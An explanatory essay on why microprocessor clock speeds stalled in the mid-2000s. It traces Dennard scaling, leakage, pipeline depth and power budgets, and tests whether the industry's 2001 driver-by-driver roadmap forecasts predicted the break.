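# Splitting computing progress into its separate drivers to foresee which trend breaks next

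## What stopped in the mid-2000s, and what kept growing?

A microprocessor is a chip that runs programs by switching tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on and off. For about three decades, manufacturers increased both the number of transistors on the chip and its clock frequency, the number of cycles it runs per second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors and a maximum clock frequency of 740 kilohertz, as Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB*, an article about Stanford's processor database.

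Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 gigahertz version of its Pentium 4, which left a 3.8 gigahertz model as its fastest chip for the foreseeable future. According to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, this ended a 25-year run in which Intel had raised its clock speeds more than 750-fold, from 5 megahertz in 1979. The charts in the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) still show clock speeds stalled, with one 4.7 gigahertz chip as a possible exception.

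Transistor counts kept growing. Intel lists 169 million transistors for a Pentium 4 of the mid-2000s. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* puts AMD's later Epyc processors at 19 billion, still on the earlier exponential trend. Jani's *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (2021) gives 54 billion for the largest chip it surveys, which is about 320 times the Pentium 4's count, or a little over eight doublings in some sixteen years. This comparison somewhat overstates the trend because it sets a desktop processor against a very large graphics chip. Long-run series share this problem. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023), for example, plots only the chip with the most transistors when several appeared in one year. Even so, an increase of a hundredfold or more is too large to come only from the choice of chips.

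An *aggregate trend* is the growth of one overall measure, such as the speed at which a processor finishes a standard set of programs. A *driver* is a separately measurable quantity whose growth contributes to the aggregate trend, such as a processor's transistor count or clock frequency. A *trend break* is a lasting change in a growth rate, rather than a noisy year. The National Research Council found that processor scores on two widely used benchmark suites grew steadily by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards. The curve before 2004 showed no sign of the slowdown. The question is whether forecasters can predict such a break by following the drivers when they cannot do so by extending the aggregate curve.

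### The rules that tied the drivers together

Three more quantities are needed to explain the break. *Feature size* is the smallest dimension a manufacturing process can reliably make, and engineers name each process generation after it (130 nanometres, 90 nanometres and so on). *Supply voltage* is the voltage at which the chip's circuits run. *Power* is the energy the chip uses per second, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to be removed.

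Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor while keeping its electric field constant. Engineers divide every length and voltage by the same factor k and multiply the doping (the concentration of added impurities that makes silicon conduct) by k. The electric field is voltage divided by length, so it stays the same, and the electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter distance. The team built transistors in two sizes a factor of five apart, and once they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measured curves nearly coincided.

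Lengths have historically shrunk to about 0.7 of their former value with each process generation, so k is about 1.4. The rules then give the following changes per generation.

| Quantity | Rule | Change at k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, including insulator thickness | 1/k | × 0.7 |
| Doping | k | × 1.4 |
| Voltage | 1/k | × 0.7 |
| Current | 1/k | × 0.7 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/k | × 0.7 |
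| Switching delay | 1/k | × 0.7, so frequency can rise × 1.4 |
| Area per circuit | 1/k² | × 0.5 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | × 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

The last row made this scaling practical. A manufacturer could put twice as many transistors on the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast, while the cooling problem remained, in the 1974 paper's words, "essentially unchanged".

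### What happens when the voltage stays put

The last row follows from a short formula. Each time a circuit switches on and off again, it charges and discharges a small capacitance, and this turns an energy of capacitance times voltage squared into heat. Multiplying by the number of cycles per second and by the number of transistors in a given area gives

power per unit of area = transistors per unit of area × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

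The formula leaves out leakage and assumes that the share of transistors switching in each cycle stays the same. Here are three cases for one generation, in rounded numbers.

| Case | Transistors per area | Capacitance | Voltage² | Frequency | Power per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls with size | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Voltage fixed | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Voltage and frequency both fixed | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

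With a fixed voltage, heat per unit of area doubles each generation. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reached the same result for the chips of its day, a fourfold rise in two generations. In the third row, heat still rises by a factor of 1.4 at a constant clock frequency, because there are twice as many transistors, each with 0.7 times the capacitance. Designers who stop raising the frequency must also reduce power in other ways, for instance by lowering the voltage slightly or leaving parts of the chip idle.

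Real chips never matched any of these rows exactly. In the lecture slides *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, Kogge (2011) models voltage as falling with the 0.7th power of the shrink factor before 2004, and with only the 0.2th power after. If frequency still rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation, the formula then shows that heat per area was already growing by a factor of about 1.2 per generation while the rules supposedly held, and by about 1.7 after 2004.

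Danowitz and colleagues did the same kind of calculation over a longer period, from Intel's 80386 of the mid-1980s to the Pentium 4. Feature size shrank by a factor of 16, voltage fell by a factor of about 4, and frequency rose 200-fold. The formula predicts a 200-fold rise in heat per area from these changes, but the measured rise was about 32-fold. Power-saving circuit techniques, such as cutting off the clock signal to idle parts of the chip, account for the gap. Those savings had grown for years and then levelled off, which removed one of the limits on rising heat.

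### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a hot chip, it grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt, according to 2006 figures from Dennard and colleagues. This rate depends on temperature and hardly at all on size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't solve the problem.

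By the 90 nanometre generation, with supplies at 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage was a significant part of total power in fast chips. The same 2006 paper finds that lowering the threshold and supply voltages further would have raised total power for a given performance. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, concludes that these voltages no longer fell automatically with each new process. Designers now chose them by balancing leakage against speed.

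Thin insulators leaked too. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* summarises a 2004 press report in which Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said "Classical scaling is dead". By then, the most critical parts of the transistor were only five or six atoms thick.

### Did the break hit one component?

In the published series, clock frequency stopped following its earlier trend in the mid-2000s, while transistor count continued on its trend. The common account that one component of progress broke and the rest carried on is a fair description of these series, but it fits the factors underlying them less neatly.

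The decline in voltage slowed first. Horowitz and colleagues place the slowdown at the 130 nanometre generation, and at 180 nanometres for the fastest processors. That is one or two generations before the 90 nanometre Pentium 4, whose clock speed stopped rising. The later voltage data are poor because newer processors set their own voltage within a range, and Danowitz and colleagues could plot only the specified maximum.

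The Stanford data show that gates, the small groups of transistors that each perform one logical step, kept getting faster while clock frequency stood still. Clock frequency also depends on how many gates a signal must pass through in one cycle. Designers had been cutting that number for years by dividing each instruction's work into more and shorter stages, from two in the 80386 to more than thirty in the last Pentium 4 design. This is why Horowitz and colleagues found that clock frequency roughly doubled each generation, rather than rising by the factor of 1.4 predicted by the 1974 rules. Without the extra stages, according to Danowitz and colleagues, microprocessors around 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz.

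A good part of the rise in clock speed came from dividing processor pipelines into shorter stages, which has a natural limit and wastes energy. When power became the constraint, designers went back to fewer, longer stages. Clock frequency dropped, and faster gates took several years to make up the difference. This one-time drop explains part of the flat stretch in the frequency chart.

Designers gave up increases in clock frequency. "It was not that we couldn't get there," Intel marketing manager Jeff Austin said of the 4 gigahertz chip in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. He objected to how performance and power consumption scaled beyond a certain point. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) mentions that Intel ran samples at still higher speeds in the laboratory, using cooling equipment impractical for an office. Intel's account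 of its own cancelled product deserves some suspicion, but the gate-speed data support it. Intel shifted its effort to chips with two processors, which speed up only programs that can split their work.

In the mid-2000s, heat constrained several trends at once. Clock frequency leveled off, and so did chip power consumption, which had also grown exponentially for years. Growth in benchmark scores slowed too. Transistor count and gate speed kept increasing, although transistor cost and density ran into separate problems later.

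### When did it happen?

Sources that agree on the cause date the stall anywhere from 2000 to 2007. Danowitz and colleagues say frequencies stagnated from 2000, though they say the industry hit the power limit in about 2005. Sutter plots Intel's product launches and finds a sharp flattening at the start of 2003. Kogge chooses 2004 based on data from the ten fastest supercomputers, and the trend in benchmark scores changes in about the same year. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 2007, the year manufacturers redesigned the transistor's insulating layer.

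The earliest date is hard to reconcile with Intel's own products, which reached 2 gigahertz only in August 2001 and nearly doubled that by the end of 2004. The remaining dates probably differ mostly because they are based on different data series, which track the fastest chip on sale, the chips in large machines, or the manufacturing process. Seven years is more than three process generations at the pace of that period, so a forecaster's score on this break depends heavily on which date the scorer uses.

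The change was even harder to recognize at the time. When Intel cancelled its 4 gigahertz chip on 14 October 2004, its spokesman gave no specific reason, and an outside analyst suggested that heat was to blame (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). The Register (2004) reported that Intel would likely pass 4 gigahertz in 2006. Most observers saw the cancellation as a delay, within the normal variation of a long trend. Sutter interpreted it correctly within two months by looking beyond the frequency curve to heat, power consumption and leakage. He calculated that the curve alone would have put a 10 gigahertz Pentium on sale by early 2005.

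Someone tracking each driver separately could have read about the physical cause beforehand. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink along with everything else, although they raised it mainly as a concern for memory chips. In 2002, two years before the cancellation, *Life Is CMOS*, by Sery, Borkar and De at Intel, described techniques for controlling leakage power.

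Supply voltage had also stopped falling before the mid-2000s, without halting performance growth. It stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations of chips, because the switch to a circuit design called CMOS had cut power so much that nobody needed a lower voltage. An observer who predicted a break whenever voltage went flat would have been wrong for more than a decade before being right. A better forecast required knowing how much spare power and cooling capacity remained, and which driver designers would sacrifice when it ran out. The chip industry published targets for each driver years in advance, and these targets record what the best-informed observers expected.

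## How is performance split into drivers, and how is the distance to each limit measured?

To use targets for separate drivers, a forecaster has to know how the drivers combine. The work that a processor chip completes per second is the product of five quantities:

performance = gate speed × cycles per gate delay × work per cycle × cores × share of cores in use

A *core* is a complete processor, and one chip may hold many. The last factor is there because software often leaves some cores idle.

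Engineers measure the first two factors with a common unit, the *FO4 delay*. This is the time an inverter (a gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1) needs to drive four copies of itself. Faster transistors shorten the FO4 delay, and shorter pipeline stages reduce the number of FO4 delays in a cycle. If the delay is 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a cycle takes 20 of them, the cycle lasts 800 picoseconds and the clock runs at 1.25 gigahertz. Designers can double that frequency with gates that are twice as fast or with half as much logic in each stage, and a frequency chart doesn't show which they used.

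The units cancel, so the equation holds by definition for any chip. The forecaster still has to find out why each factor grows and how long that growth can continue.

Other splits are just as correct. *iLORE* (Furman, 2021), a thesis that builds a database of processor history, uses the textbook split, in which a program's running time is the number of instructions it executes, times the cycles per instruction, times the length of a cycle. This split includes the effect of the compiler, the software that translates a program into processor instructions, because a better compiler can reduce the number of instructions. It doesn't separate pipeline depth from gate speed, since shorter pipeline stages and faster gates both shorten the cycle.

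### Growth rates add up

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithmic growth rates of the five factors therefore add up to that of performance, and each driver has a share of the total:

share of a driver = ln(factor by which the driver grew) / ln(factor by which the aggregate grew)

Clock frequency is a simple example because it has only two factors. Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues traced seven generations of Intel processors up to 2002 in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*. Frequency rose about 60-fold in twelve years. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of 8, and shorter pipeline stages contributed a factor of 7 by cutting the cycle from 84 FO4 delays to 12. The product, 56, is close to the measured 60. Since ln 8 is 2.08 and ln 7 is 1.95, smaller transistors account for 52% of the growth and shorter stages for 48%. Annual growth rates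 can't be added in this way, because the two drivers' rates of about 19% and 18% combine to about 40% rather than 37%.

*Clock Rate versus IPC*, an earlier paper by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, gives a similar rate for the second driver. It puts the clock cycle of Intel's processors at 53 FO4 delays in 1992 and 15 in 2000, which is also a fall by a factor of about 1.17 a year. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the two papers share several researchers and the same rule for estimating gate delays.

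Each driver's share of growth can change a great deal while the overall trend stays the same. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* describes an example. Work per cycle and clock frequency had each been growing tenfold per decade, so performance grew roughly a hundredfold. When work per cycle levelled off, designers raised clock frequency faster, by up to a hundredfold per decade. Performance kept growing at about the same rate, but almost all of its growth now came from clock frequency.

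Recent server chips rely much more on cores. AMD (2026) estimates that its Epyc processor code-named Venice is 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor on a standard integer benchmark. The maximum number of threads (instruction streams a chip can run at once) rises from 384 to 512, a factor of 1.33. If the benchmark keeps every thread busy, the extra threads account for about half of the logarithmic growth. The 1.8 figure is AMD's own estimate, and the benchmark may benefit more from many cores than most software does.

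### When the parts don't multiply

When performance is the product of several factors, a 10% gain in any one of them raises performance by 10%, but when a bottleneck limits performance, only a gain in the slowest part helps.

The last two factors of the performance equation, the number of cores and the share of them in use, behave partly like a bottleneck. Suppose a program spends 95% of its running time on work that many cores can share and 5% on work that only one core can do. On 64 cores it runs about 15 times as fast as on one. Doubling the number of cores to 128 adds only 13%, and no number of cores can make the program more than 20 times as fast. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. Multiplying the factors still gives the right performance, but the share of cores in use falls as the number of cores rises, so a forecaster can't extrapolate the two separately.

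Main memory is an older bottleneck. Its delay improved only slowly, so doubling the clock frequency usually doesn't double performance, as Danowitz and colleagues explain. Designers compensated by enlarging the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The rate at which a program fails to find its data there is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the cache's size, so each doubling of frequency requires about four times the cache to keep the share of time lost to waiting constant. The growing supply of transistors made these larger caches possible. Performance looked like a smooth product of its factors partly because growth in transistor counts offset the slow improvement in memory delay.

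When drivers multiply together, one that stalls removes only its own share of the growth, but when one driver is a bottleneck, a stall may have no effect for years and then hold back overall performance. A forecaster who has the right growth rates but is wrong about how the drivers combine can therefore get both the date and the size of a break wrong.

### Separating manufacturing from design

The Stanford database, built to measure these contributions, holds data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Danowitz and colleagues estimated how fast each would run if all were made with the same manufacturing process. They multiplied a chip's benchmark score by the ratio of the old process's FO4 delay to the new one's, so if gates in the new process were ten times as fast, an old design got ten times its original score. They also enlarged each old design's cache by the fourfold rule and ignored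 wire delays. Any remaining difference between two chips had to come from design or software.

The benchmark suite changed several times over the period, so the team also had to convert the older results. They used the geometric mean of the score ratios from machines that had scores on two versions.

After these corrections, chips still showed a hundredfold improvement since the Intel 80386 of the mid-1980s, which came from design and software together. Manufacturing contributed nearly the same amount, so design and software have a share of about half, and manufacturing has the other half. Furman later redrew the Stanford frequency chart from more sources and got a nearly identical curve up to 2011. This is only a partial check, because he had filled gaps in his data from the Stanford database.

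The half of the performance gain attributed to design also includes the effects of compilers. On Libquantum, one program in the benchmark suite, compilers raised the score 18-fold on the same Intel architecture. For many supposedly single-core scores, the compiler was also set to spread the program over several cores automatically. Because design's share is a remainder, it includes whatever the measured factors leave out, along with their errors, and is a poor basis for extrapolation until someone splits it further.

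The same database provides the figures to split growth in transistor count into its drivers. In the 25 years after the 80386, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold while the count grew 16,000-fold, so shrinking accounts for about 86% of the growth on a log scale. The remaining factor of four came from larger chips, which grew from 103 to as much as 296 square millimetres, and from changes in layout. By 2005, designers had reduced the area of an average transistor fourfold relative to the smallest feature the process could make. They later lost about half of this gain, but the transistor count stayed on its trend.

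The Stanford team's figure for clocks driven by gate speed alone is 500 megahertz. Computers running at that frequency would have been less than six times slower, because longer stages do more work per cycle, which would have made up for part of the lost frequency.

### How to calculate the time to a limit

*Headroom* is the factor by which a driver can still improve before it reaches a known limit. If the growth rate stays constant, the time left is

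time to limit = ln(limit / present value) / log growth rate

For a quantity that falls, such as FO4 delays per cycle, the ratio is the other way round.

Pipelining is a good example because engineers had published figures for every term. *System Drivers* (2001), part of the industry's joint International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), attributes a doubling of clock frequency per process generation to two factors of roughly 1.4, one from faster devices and the other from shorter pipeline stages. It puts the clock cycle at 32 FO4 delays in the 180 nanometre generation and 26 in the 130 nanometre generation.

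Pipeline stages can't keep getting shorter. A circuit can't form a clean clock pulse in less than 6 to 8 FO4 delays. Every stage also needs a storage element to hold its result for the next one, which takes 1 to 3 delays however little logic the stage contains. The roadmap gives 14 to 16 delays as a practical limit, since a processor has to reach its nearest cache and add 64-bit numbers quickly.

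Going from about 25 delays per cycle to 12 takes ln(25/12) / ln 1.4 = 0.73 / 0.34, or about two generations. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column uses the slower rate implied by the roadmap's figures, which fall from 32 to 26, a factor of only 1.23.

| FO4 delays per cycle | Reason for this value | Generations at 1.4 | Generations at 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Upper end of the practical limit | 1.3 | 2.1 |
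| 12 | Value that later roadmaps adopted | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | Upper end of the floor for clock pulses | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Lower end of the floor for clock pulses | 4.2 | 6.9 |

At the historical rate, the floor was about three and a half to four generations away. Even on the most generous assumptions in the table, it was only seven generations away. This technique supplied half the growth in clock frequency, so once it reached the floor, frequency could rise only by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2, unless another source of growth replaced it.

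The present value is the least reliable number in the calculation. The roadmap gives 26 FO4 delays per cycle for the 130 nanometre generation, while Hrishikesh and colleagues give 12 for an Intel processor of that generation. Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* collects estimates between about 12 and 16 for advanced processors of the time. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Hrishikesh's team estimated the FO4 delay from the nominal length of a transistor's gate. They warned that real gates in Intel's 130 nanometre process could differ substantially from that length. If the gates were shorter, the FO4 delay was shorter too, and more delays fitted into a cycle.

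Hrishikesh and colleagues found that performance peaks at 7.8 delays per cycle. The forecast for when designers would have reached that point changes considerably with the assumed starting count and pace. Starting from 12 delays and continuing at the pace of the preceding twelve years, they would have needed about 2.7 years. Starting from 26 and reducing the count by a factor of 1.4 every two-year generation, they would have needed about seven.

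Under the formula, a factor-of-two error in either the limit or the present value moves the forecast date by one doubling time of the driver. A rough estimate of the limit is therefore good enough for a driver that doubles every year, but the same error makes the forecast almost useless for one that doubles every decade.

### Four kinds of limit

Physical floors are the hardest limits to dispute. Besides the clock pulse, the adder limits how short a cycle can be, because a processor that runs two dependent additions in consecutive cycles must finish the first within one cycle. Agarwal and colleagues took 5.5 FO4 delays, the time a highly optimised 64-bit adder needs, as the strict lower bound. They thought even eight would be difficult after allowing for storage and for routing the result back to the input. Temperature sets a similar floor through leakage, which kept engineers from lowering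 the threshold voltage.

Design tricks run out earlier, because their benefits shrink well before the floor. Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264 and varied the useful logic per stage from 2 to 16 delays, with 1.8 delays of overhead. In a version that executed instructions in order, cutting the logic from 10 delays to 6 raised the clock frequency by 50% but performance by only 9%. Shorter stages make the pipeline longer, and a longer pipeline loses more cycles whenever one instruction has to wait for another or the processor mispredicts a branch. A forecaster who measures headroom in gigahertz will therefore overstate how much performance can still improve. The power-saving circuit techniques ran out in the same way, at a total benefit of about eightfold.

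Other limits are budgets. A chip can physically use 1,000 watts, but someone has to remove the heat and pay for the electricity. Chip area and the money for a factory are also budgets. Budgets can grow when customers value the product enough, so they are harder to estimate than a floor, and a trend that seemed about to end sometimes continues.

An economic optimum is the point beyond which the drawbacks of improving a driver further outweigh the benefits. In *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance* (2002), Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues at IBM looked for the best pipeline depth. Studies that considered only speed had found optima between about 8 and 11 FO4 delays per stage. When the IBM team added a model of power consumption based on the circuits of an existing PowerPC processor, the optimum rose to about 18. Hrishikesh and colleagues had found an optimum of 7.8 delays, which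 they converted to 3.6 gigahertz in a 100 nanometre process. By the same conversion, 18 delays corresponds to about 1.5 gigahertz.

IBM's optimum of 18 delays per cycle is only one generation away from 25, and processors that Hrishikesh and colleagues put at 12 had already passed it. The optimum depends on how heavily the designer weights speed against power, so a company that sells processors to home users on clock speed could rationally go below 18. Unlike the floor, IBM's figure still gives forecasters a depth from which designers might return to shallower pipelines.

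The best amount of useful logic per pipeline stage can change as other parts of the computer improve. An older study of the Cray-1S supercomputer put it at the equivalent of about 11 FO4 delays for ordinary programs, while Hrishikesh and colleagues found 6 for their modern design. When they gave the simulated processor a slow memory without caches, like the Cray's, the optimum returned to 11. Better memory had made room for deeper pipelines, so anyone who had treated 11 as a permanent limit would have predicted the end of gains from pipelining too early.

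### Growth that uses up a bounded resource

Aggregate performance growing faster than the underlying technology is a useful warning sign, because another driver must account for the difference. If that driver is increased spending, the growth will eventually end, even if every curve looks smooth.

Power density shows how to calculate one. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4 it rose about 32-fold, where the power formula predicted 200-fold.

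Feature size shrank 16-fold over that period, which amounts to eight generations. The predicted factor per generation is 1.94 and the measured factor is 1.54, and the power-saving techniques account for the difference. In 2001 the ITRS described voltage as historically falling to 0.85 of its previous value each generation while frequency doubled. With these values the formula gives a factor of 2.0, close to the predicted 1.94.

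Suppose cooling technology allows twice the present power density. If power density grows by a factor of 1.54 per generation, it reaches that limit in 1.6 generations. If the savings from one design trick stop growing, the factor rises to 1.94 and power density reaches the limit in only about one generation, even though the power budget and the clock trend have not changed.

In 2002 Srinivasan and colleagues described high-end server chips as still "somewhat below" the power limits of their packages and cooling. The phrase doesn't specify how far below, and desktop chips had other limits. But if the server chips were within a factor of two of their limits, power would become a constraint in one or two generations, well before pipelining reached its floor. A forecaster who calculated the headroom of every driver in the performance equation would have missed this, because power isn't one of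 those drivers.

Chip area can serve as a similar reserve. According to ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013), if manufacturers keep raising transistor counts by a factor of 1.6 per generation while feature spacing shrinks more slowly, chip area grows rapidly. For example, if density rises by a factor of only 1.4 per generation, the area has to grow by 14% each time and doubles in about five generations. The transistor count stays on trend until the chip becomes too large to make or sell.

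In *AMD shows where extra CPU performance came from the past decade*, De Maesschalck (2019) reports that AMD attributed 40% of its gains to manufacturing, 17% to processor architecture, 15% to power management and 8% to compilers. The other 20% came from the two reserves, with larger chips contributing 12% and higher power consumption 8%. If these percentages are logarithmic shares, a doubling that took 2.5 years would take about three once both reserves were gone.

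The trade site The Next Platform gives a similar breakdown with the underlying rates. Performance doubled every two-plus years, while the two technologies it depended on most improved more slowly. Transistor density doubled every three years and energy efficiency in nearly four. AMD could keep this up for more than a decade, which is a reason to treat the gap as evidence of a limit ahead but not of when it will arrive.

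### Power ties the drivers together

Designers can't change the five factors in the performance equation independently, because frequency, voltage and the number of active transistors all draw on the same power budget. A gain in one may force a loss in another.

The 2001 roadmap gives the example of two cores that each run at half the frequency and half the voltage of one faster core and can match its throughput. Switching power grows with frequency and with the square of voltage, so the pair uses 2 × ½ × ¼, or a quarter, of the power. The whole saving comes from the lower voltage, because at the original voltage the pair would use 2 × ½, or as much power as the single core. Using more cores instead of a higher clock frequency therefore saved the most power while voltage could still be lowered, and by the mid-2000s it could fall little further.

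More cores had a second advantage because of *Pollack's rule*. A single core's performance grows only with about the square root of its complexity, so a core with twice as many transistors is about 1.4 times as fast. The Stanford data give an exponent of 0.46 for area and 0.37 for transistor count, which means a 38% gain from doubling the area or a 29% gain from doubling the transistor count. Two separate cores can double performance if the software divides its work well. Designers can therefore use extra transistors to increase either work per cycle or the number of cores, and the effect on performance depends on which they choose.

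Clock frequency and work per cycle also trade off against each other. Agarwal and colleagues called improvements in the two "directly antagonistic" in future conventional designs. As wires became slower relative to gates, a signal could reach less of the chip in one cycle, and a faster clock shortened that reach further. Designers would have to shrink the chip's structures or spend more cycles reaching them. The team concluded that annual clock growth would have to fall from about 50% to between 12% and 17%, and that combining separate optimistic trends for the two drivers would overstate future performance.

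Growth shares need the same caution because they describe what happened under the combination of choices that designers made. A 48% share for pipelining does not mean that a chip without it would have lost 48% of the growth in performance, because its designers would have used the transistors and power differently.

### A different split can point to a different limit

Agarwal and colleagues built a model from gate delays and wire delays in which wires became the obstacle. Danowitz and colleagues left wire delay out of the same calculation because designers usually divide long wires into several pipeline stages, and the 2001 roadmap treats long wires the same way. *The Revolution Inside the Box* describes how researchers around 2000 concentrated on problems such as wire delay because they assumed that pipelines would keep getting deeper and clocks faster. That assumption failed before wire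 delay could become the limit. Splitting performance into drivers draws attention to the limits of the drivers included, so a careful study can focus on the wrong limit.

Performance can also be split into clock frequency and work per cycle. Furman divided each processor's benchmark score by its clock frequency and plotted the result against frequency. The plot clearly shows that manufacturers mostly raised frequency until their designs reached about 2.7 gigahertz, and then relied more on work per cycle. But clock frequency depends on both gate speed and pipeline depth, so the plot can't show that gates kept getting faster after frequency stalled. A reader could easily conclude that the transistors themselves had stopped improving.

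For the break of the mid-2000s, the most useful split has only two factors:

performance = work per joule × watts

Like the longer equation, this one is true by definition, and it includes power, which was about to reach its limit. Performance could grow faster than work per joule while designers could keep raising power, but only as fast once power stopped growing. Forecasters still need the longer equation to work out whether designers will give up frequency, voltage or active transistors to stay within the power budget. To use both equations, they also need to know which resource is close to its limit before the limit takes effect. In 2001, the industry's own engineers had the figures for most of these resources.

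## Did the chip industry's driver-by-driver forecasts foresee the stall in clock speed?

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) is the best natural test of the method, because the industry's engineers forecast a figure for each driver years in advance. In the 2001 edition, they correctly warned that shorter pipeline stages would soon stop adding to clock frequency, about three years before Intel cancelled its 4 gigahertz Pentium 4. They also projected a clock speed of 6.7 gigahertz for 2007, which no manufacturer came near.

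### How the engineers made the roadmap

The US Semiconductor Industry Association coordinated the first roadmap in 1992, and industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. According to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts worked on the 2001 edition. Slightly more than half came from chip makers, and most of the others from equipment suppliers, research institutes and universities. They formed twelve working groups for areas such as lithography (the printing of circuit patterns), packaging and design.

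A central committee maintained summary tables of feature size, supply voltage, clock frequency, power and cost, with a column for each year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Each working group had to work out what its own technology must achieve for the industry to meet those figures. The tables dated a technology by the year the first two companies brought it into volume production, so it is fair to compare the clock figures with the fastest processor on sale, not the average one.

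The colour of each cell showed how confident the engineers were. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were already refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what the figure required. In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), the chair of the Design group also defined a red cell as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

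However, red could mean two different things, and the colour didn't show which. In some cells, the engineers expected the industry to reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any current proposal. In others, they expected that the industry never would, because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. The ITRS summary also cautions that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat any number as certain, whatever its colour.

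### What the 2001 edition projected

The Design group started from the split described in the previous section, in which clock frequency doubled each generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter pipeline stages. It expected the second factor to run out, and its forecast held the clock cycle at 16 FO4 delays from the 90 nanometre generation on. The group wrote in the 2001 ITRS chapter on system drivers that clocks would then speed up only as fast as transistors did, unless someone found new circuits or architectures.

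These two drivers are enough to reconstruct the published clock figures. Kahng lists the projected delay of a single transistor for each year, and the roadmap sets one FO4 delay at roughly 14 transistor delays. Dividing the projected clock period by the FO4 delay gives the number of FO4 delays per cycle that the engineers must have assumed.

| Year | Transistor delay (picoseconds) | FO4 delay (picoseconds) | Projected clock (GHz) | FO4 delays per cycle |
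|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.63 | 22.8 | 1.68 | 26 |
| 2003 | 1.16 | 16.2 | 3.09 | 20 |
| 2005 | 0.86 | 12.0 | 5.17 | 16 |
| 2007 | 0.66 | 9.2 | 6.74 | 16 |
| 2016 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 28.75 | 16 |

The 2001 edition projected that clock speed would triple from 2001 to 2005, or grow 32% a year, with faster transistors contributing a factor of 1.9 and shorter pipeline stages a factor of 1.6. From 2005 to 2016, it projected no further gain from shorter stages and growth of about 17% a year. The forecast date of the trend break was within about a year of the real one, but the predicted slowdown was much too small, since growth nearly stopped instead of falling by roughly half.

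This calculation uses two drivers, neither of them power or cooling, and reproduces the whole row of clock figures to within a few per cent. The engineers therefore can't have lowered those figures to keep the chip cool.

The 17% figure isn't quite an independent forecast either. Kahng describes it as the goal for transistor speed, set at the historical rate. Device engineers then looked for transistors that would meet it. The Design group had split the aggregate trend into two drivers, worked out the limit of one, and extrapolated the other.

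### How the projection compares with the clocks on sale

The table below compares the 2001 edition's clock-speed forecast with two extrapolations that start from its 2001 figure and double every generation. One assumes two-year generations, as in the preceding years. The other assumes three-year generations, the pace the 2001 edition expected the industry to return to. The 2007 edition's column starts at its own figure of 4.7 gigahertz and grows by 8% a year, the rate its engineers adopted. All values are in gigahertz.

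| Year | 2001 edition | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years | 2007 edition | Fastest on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 | – | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.8, or 4.7 for one design |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 38 | 13.5 | 5.9 | under 6 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 305 | 54 | 9.4 | under 6 |

The driver-by-driver forecast was more accurate than the two-year extrapolation. For 2005, it was 36% above the clock speed of Intel's fastest chip, while the extrapolation was 77% above it. For 2007, the driver-by-driver forecast was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, depending on which chip is used for comparison, and the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 3 to 3.5.

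The 2001 edition does less well against a forecast that frequency would double every three years. That forecast keeps the doubling per generation and accepts the engineers' view that generations would slow down. It gives the same figure for 2007 as the 2001 edition and a better one for 2005. The ceiling on pipelining brings the 2001 edition clearly below it only after 2007, and by then both are far too high. Much of the apparent benefit of splitting frequency therefore depends on how long the forecaster thought a generation would last, which was itself doubtful. Kahng noted that memory chips should return to three-year generations after 2001, and added "but….so we have said before".

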